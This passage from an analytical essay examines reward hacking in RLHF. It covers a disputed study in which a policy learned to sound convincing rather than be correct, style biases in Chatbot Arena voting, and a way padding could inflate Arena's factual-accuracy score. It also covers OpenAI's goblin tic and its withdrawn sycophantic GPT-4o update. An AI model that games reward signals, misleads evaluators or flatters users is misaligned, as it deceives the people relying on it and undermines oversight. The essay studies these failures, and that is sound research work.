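Other researchers later examined the published code and found that, in the question-answering experiments, neither reward model received the passage when it scored an argument about it. The policy received only the first 482 tokens. The critics used GPT-4o to check whether these shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the question, and it classified 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples as insufficient.

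A policy in that position can hardly learn to be right, but it can learn to be convincing, and a reward model without the passage cannot distinguish convincing answers from correct ones.

The critics re-ran the experiment with the general reward model, without human evaluators. With the original setup they got the original pattern, in which proxy reward rose and accuracy slipped a little. They also noticed that the trained policy gave the same letter, always A or always B, in about 98% of its answers. (The starting model already answered B 88.5% of the time.)

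They then gave the full passage to both models, which meant switching from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1. They also required the policy to reason before answering, and marked in the reward model's prompt which quotations appeared in the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. These changes are modest for a commercial training run, but they reversed the result. Marking false quotations should also have removed much of the reward for inventing them.

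When the critics went back to using the shortened passages but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell. They conclude that reward hacking disappeared, because they define it as rising proxy reward with falling accuracy. Under the broader definition used here, rising proxy reward with flat accuracy would still indicate an exploit. Wen and colleagues had also reported flat accuracy alongside the rise in human approval. A policy that is right 72% of the time could still have become more convincing in the 28% of cases where it is wrong, and testing this would require another human study.

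The reruns cover one of the three settings. According to the code, the task-specific reward model has the same defect in a worse form, because it was also trained without passages. In programming, the input limit cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases, and the 384-token limit on programs may have encouraged dense code. The critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. They don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

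The original researchers replied that flawed supervision was part of the study's design. They argued that people with little time can't check a long document either, and that many developers without the computing resources of the largest laboratories truncate their inputs. They stand by the word "unintended" because they had not prompted the policy to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

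The reply is reasonable about intent, but the estimate of the effect's size is still doubtful. A hurried judge sees part of the evidence, and the evaluators in this study had the whole passage, but the reward model had none of it. The question-answering figures therefore describe training in which nobody could check the answers. They are a poor guide to RLHF on questions where the reward model can sometimes tell right answers from wrong ones. The programming figures are more reliable, but they come from a hand-written test rather than a learned reward model.

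### What voters reward

Votes from the public cover far more prompts. On Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks one. The site ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each model a single strength. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that then ran the site, added style to the formula:

P(model A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z).

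Here β is a model's strength, z holds the style differences between the two answers, and γ holds the weights the regression estimates for them. The style features are length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature, z is the difference divided by the sum, then normalized, so 40 tokens against 20 counts as a large difference and 520 against 500 as a small one.

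The weight on length was 0.249, and the weights on lists, headers and bold text were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. If normalizing means scaling to a standard deviation of one, an answer that is one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of the time against an equally strong model, and an answer with one standard deviation more lists wins 51%. Without length in the regression, the weight on lists was 0.111, so most of the apparent preference for lists arose because longer answers tend to have more of them.

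Small advantages can change the rankings when models are close. When the ranking formula accounted for style, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

Users of a second voting site, most of whom had degrees, also tended to vote for longer responses. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), a response 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These are raw rates, so they may partly reflect better models writing more.

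### Why the regression can't isolate style

The regression gives each model its own strength, so its estimate of the effect of length comes mainly from battles in which a model wrote more or less than it usually does against that opponent. But a model may write more on a given prompt because the question needs a longer answer. LMSYS give the example of a reasoning question, where a worked explanation makes the answer both longer and better. The regression attributes some of that improvement to length, and the correction then deducts it from the score of every model that writes long answers.

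Even with a correct weight, the result would be hard to interpret. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), which applies a similar correction to automated judges, treats length as a mediator, meaning that the choice of model affects length, which in turn affects the verdict. Removing the effect of length makes sense if the extra words are padding, but if they contain the explanation the user wanted, the correction removes part of what made the model good.

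Such regression weights may not show what causes users' preferences. In Scale AI's results, users tended to prefer the response that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but also that the regression may be missing some other difference between the responses.

Any style feature that the regression doesn't measure still counts towards a model's estimated strength. Arena, as Chatbot Arena is now called, later added emoji and tone to the regression. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. With these features included, Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking. Arena described that version of Maverick as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta's customization evidently favoured features that voters like, though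 the drop doesn't show whether training instilled them as general habits.

A single weight for each feature also assumes that people value it equally in every context. Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users ask the model to insult them. In August 2025, Arena stopped applying the style correction by default to its ranking of models with web search, after finding that style had different effects there.

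Experiments avoid some of these difficulties by deliberately changing the answer. The judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewriting experiment usually preferred the shorter version, so the voters' preference for length may be partly a preference for content. Those judges favored lists about as much as the reward models did, so human ratings probably wouldn't show that a policy overuses lists on short questions.

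Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance* (2025), tested the opposite case, in which the content is wrong but the presentation is sound. They had crowd workers, experts and language models rate answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. Rating accuracy separately from other qualities made the language models' evaluations much better but did not significantly improve the crowd's. Some crowd workers may not have noticed the errors, in which case asking them to weigh accuracy more heavily would not help.

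### Checking the claims instead

In July 2026 Arena added a ranking that measures factual accuracy directly. Its system extracts the checkable claims from both answers in a battle, has search agents estimate the probability that each is true, and compares the averages. A combined score weights this comparison at 25% and human votes at 75% by default. The data cover more than 2 million claims. In ordinary text conversations, models made about five checkable claims per response and 87% of the claims were true, or roughly two false claims in every three responses.

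Across models, factual accuracy and popularity had only a weak positive correlation, and most of the models that voters ranked highest lost points as accuracy counted for more. Voters may have overlooked errors in attractive answers, or they may have noticed the errors but cared more about something else, such as whether the answer addressed their question. Arena notes that a refusal deserves to lose even though it contains no false claims.

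A policy could exploit this measure on almost any prompt. Because the measure averages over claims, adding safe and obvious facts raises an answer's score without correcting its false claims. An answer with five claims, one of them false, has an average truth of 80%, and adding fifteen such facts would raise it to 95%. The combined score also includes human votes, but voters might not penalize the padding either, since they tend to favour longer answers.

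Since 30 July 2026, Arena has also offered evaluations that rank models without new votes, using reward models based on its users' preferences. A policy trained on the same votes could score well on these evaluations by exploiting a bias that the voters, the training reward and the evaluating reward model all share.

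## Habits that spread in deployed assistants

Early chat assistants had recognizable habits. Lambert's *Lecture 9* lists hedging, needless apologies, and stock phrases such as "Certainly!" and "As an AI language model." Lambert and Calandra's *The Alignment Ceiling* attributes the stock phrases to reward models that overvalued them, though they were of no use to the reader. If this is right, the phrases were amortized exploits, but the work is a position paper and did not test ChatGPT's reward model. Lambert's *Over Optimization* calls it an open question which training errors cause such failures. It also warns against blaming the training method alone when a model refuses an innocent question, such as how to kill a Linux process, because the developers' data guidelines and system prompts also played a part.

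A much better documented case dates from April 2026, when OpenAI explained why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins.

### A reward that favoured goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors, a habit that became measurable with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes an example from a user: "because ovens are filthy little goblins."

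Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar in conversation, so OpenAI looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the investigators to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't look especially alarming at the time, and OpenAI only began to find the cause after a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

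Most of the goblin mentions were in responses to users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's preset personalities. Its system prompt called for a wise mentor who undercuts pretension with playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many as a response without that personality.

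With a gap that large, the overall rate depends heavily on how many people choose Nerdy. If Nerdy's share of responses had grown from 0.5% to 2.5%, the overall rate would have roughly doubled without any change to the model. The 175% rise therefore doesn't by itself prove that training made goblins more likely.

OpenAI acknowledges that the system prompt also explains some of the concentration. To check whether a reward had contributed, the investigators used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

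That figure counts every dataset with a positive difference, however small. It would be consistent with 16 of 21 datasets, for example. If creatures had no effect on the reward, at least 16 of 21 datasets would still show a positive difference about 1% of the time. This is fairly good evidence, but somewhat weaker than it looks, because the investigators chose this reward as the most striking of several.

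The comparison also did not isolate the effect of the creature words, as a counterfactual audit would have done by changing only those words. A response with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. But training could reinforce the word whether or not it raised the score, because training reinforces whole responses.

It is debatable whether a goblin was an exploit under the Nerdy prompt, since those users had asked for something like playful metaphors. OpenAI says that a single "little goblin" could be harmless, even charming. The problem was repetition, because a reward that scores one response at a time can't penalize a joke for having appeared in the user's last five conversations. A habit can annoy users even if each response deserves its score.

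### Two routes to other conversations

The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared without it. OpenAI tracked how often the model mentioned creatures during training. As mentions increased under the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

The earlier model in which all prompts share one logit predicts this pattern, provided that each system prompt can have its own starting rate. Training under one prompt then multiplies the odds of a goblin by the same factor under every other. Suppose that goblins start out in 1.6% of responses with the Nerdy prompt and 0.02% without it, and that training triples both rates, to 4.8% and 0.06%. In relative terms the habit has transferred completely, but a Nerdy response is still 80 times as likely to contain a goblin. The concentration in one personality is therefore compatible with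 full transfer. (The choice of measure matters here. The narrowness that Zhao and colleagues measured, a difference between rates, would triple in this example.)

Best-of-n with the Nerdy reward could have increased goblin mentions for users of the Nerdy prompt, but not for anyone else. OpenAI did not report a best-of-n comparison, so it is unknown how much of the increase under the Nerdy prompt would have occurred with selection alone.

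There was also no control run without the Nerdy reward. If some other reward in the same training run favoured creature words in ordinary conversation, it would also have raised both rates together. A control run would settle the matter, but it would be expensive. OpenAI says only that the evidence, taken together, "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training. All the figures come from the company's analysis of its own data, so outside researchers can't easily check them.

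OpenAI also describes how the habit can spread through supervised fine-tuning, when developers reuse some of a model's outputs as training examples. If the rewarded outputs contain goblins, some of the examples will too, and a model that trains on them becomes more likely to mention goblins. Its outputs may then supply further examples.

Only transfer within reinforcement learning counts as amortization here, because a model that trains on reused outputs is copying text. It would learn the word just as well if a person had written the examples and no reward had ever favoured creatures. If OpenAI chose the reused outputs for their high reward, this would resemble fine-tuning on best-of-n winners, but the company doesn't say how it chose them.

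The two routes need different fixes. Developers need to filter out examples that already contain the word and also remove the reward, which could otherwise bring the word back. The routes can also reinforce each other, because copied examples can prepare a model to pick up the word in its next reinforcement learning run, much as cheating demonstrations prepared models to learn cheating in Khalifa and colleagues' coding experiments.

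### Why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions from GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. Retiring it removed the prompt under which goblins were most common but did not change the model's parameters. Based on the shares above, the overall rate of goblin mentions would fall by about two-thirds if former Nerdy users then saw them as rarely as everyone else.

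GPT-5.5 never launched with the personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI, this happened because GPT-5.5 started training before the investigators found the cause, so its training began without the repairs. A search of its supervised fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". GPT-5.5 may have acquired the habit by copying these examples, from a reward during reinforcement learning, or both, but how much each contributed is unclear.

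The investigation also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The reward audit had covered only "goblin" and "gremlin". The models had apparently learned something closer to a habit of comparing things to disreputable little creatures than a preference for one word. Habits like this are harder to remove with a word filter, since the filter can miss creatures that aren't on its list.

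OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words from its training data. Employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex immediately noticed its references to goblins, so the company also added a stopgap instruction not to mention certain creatures unless they were clearly relevant. It published a command that starts Codex without this instruction. Users could run Codex this way to measure how much of the habit remains in the parameters, although this wouldn't show how the habit developed.

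### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

A year earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because of a more serious habit. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company finished rolling it out on 25 April 2025. Two days later OpenAI changed the system prompt, which it says reduced much of the harm, and on 28 April it began to restore the previous version.

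The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI says such feedback can favour agreeable responses. It believes the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changing the weights of two rewards can reverse the direction of training, even if the scores each reward gives stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward subtracts 0.3 points for a flattering answer and the thumbs signal adds 0.5. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted average is −0.14 points, so training makes flattery rarer. With equal weights, it is +0.10 points, so training makes flattery more common. If the policy's tendency to flatter is shared across subjects, flattery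 will then increase on all of them.

OpenAI's "early assessment" is that each change "may have played a part" once the company had combined them. It adds that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, but it has no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Lambert goes further and says that the thumbs signal overpowered the primary rewards. He explains this with his intuition that reinforcement learning will always optimize whichever objective is easiest to move.

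OpenAI had tested each change separately, and each had looked beneficial. But none of its pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy, so the results don't rule out any of the changes as a cause of it. Testing a version of the update trained without the thumbs signal would be more informative, and OpenAI did not report doing so.

In the tests OpenAI did run, offline evaluation scores were fine, and the small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

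The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because the metrics OpenAI uses in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users tend to give flattering answers a thumbs-up, a policy that learns to flatter will score well in both training and the test.

Controlled experiments give some reason to expect both failures. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews three experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2026) with 2,405 participants. Those who received validating advice about a conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated the validating assistants higher. The review also covers a study in which Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points and they affirmed false beliefs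 more often, while their scores on standard benchmarks held up. A developer who looked only at user ratings and standard benchmarks could easily miss these changes.

The GPT-4o episode is weaker evidence of an amortized exploit than the goblins. Flattery, encouragement of anger and support for impulsive plans can appear in conversations on almost any subject, which fits a general habit. But OpenAI did not publish how often the model behaved this way before and after the update, how much extra reward the behaviour earned, or whether it spread beyond the kinds of prompt used in training.

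### Habits that nobody reports

Users noticed both habits, which drew public attention before they were explained. In the goblin case, the instruction in Codex attracted attention first. Kerns (2026), in *OpenAI explains why ChatGPT was obsessed with goblins for a while*, mentions a Reddit post about the instruction, and Mother Jones notes that Wired reported on it the day before OpenAI published its account.

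Cases found this way are a biased sample of learned habits. Published cases probably overrepresent odd vocabulary and underrepresent length, lists and confidence, the features that audits and training experiments would lead one to expect. The word "goblin" in an answer about ovens is easy to notice, but an answer that is a hundred words too long, or that omits an expression of doubt, looks normal unless someone compares it with many others. Even with goblins, the first investigation counted the word only because one researcher had happened to see it.

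Other developers have also reported on their models' habits. Wu and colleagues reviewed the current models of eight developers up to 1 October 2026, and the closest parallel they describe is Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, released on 22 September. The model sometimes called a software tool more than once in a single response with identical arguments. Xiaomi replaced the model three days later under the same name, then published a diagnosis. How often the model repeated calls varied with the software framework that ran it. Xiaomi's measurements covered these repeated actions but not repeated phrases in conversation.

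Anthropic addressed complaints about opaque phrasing and jargon when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. It also reported an automated audit of sycophancy, which it defines as unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Opus 5 averaged 1.77, with about 4,000 investigations of each. OpenAI had no such test before it released the GPT-4o update. Anthropic's scores measure behaviour under one audit procedure and, as Wu and colleagues point out, are not percentages of everyday conversations. They also don't show which part of training changed the behaviour.

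In the same month, OpenAI published before-and-after examples showing how it had reduced stock terminology and low-value detail in two GPT-6 models. Wu and colleagues describe these as selected demonstrations of the company's goals, not as a measurement of how often such phrases occur.

Researchers outside the companies can count the words a model uses, but they usually can't see the rewards used to train it. Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words that language models seem to overuse in scientific abstracts. Comparisons between models suggested that preference training may contribute, but a small study with human raters did not establish the mechanism. Users know even less about why a model writes as it does. When users of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash complained about coined expressions and convoluted prose, some blamed distillation from another model, but they had no way to check.

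A habit may come from the system prompt rather than from training. Noqta reports that Claude kept telling users to get some sleep, in one case at 8:30 in the morning, and that an Anthropic employee called this "a bit of a character tic". The site itself attributes the behaviour to system prompt instructions about users' wellbeing.
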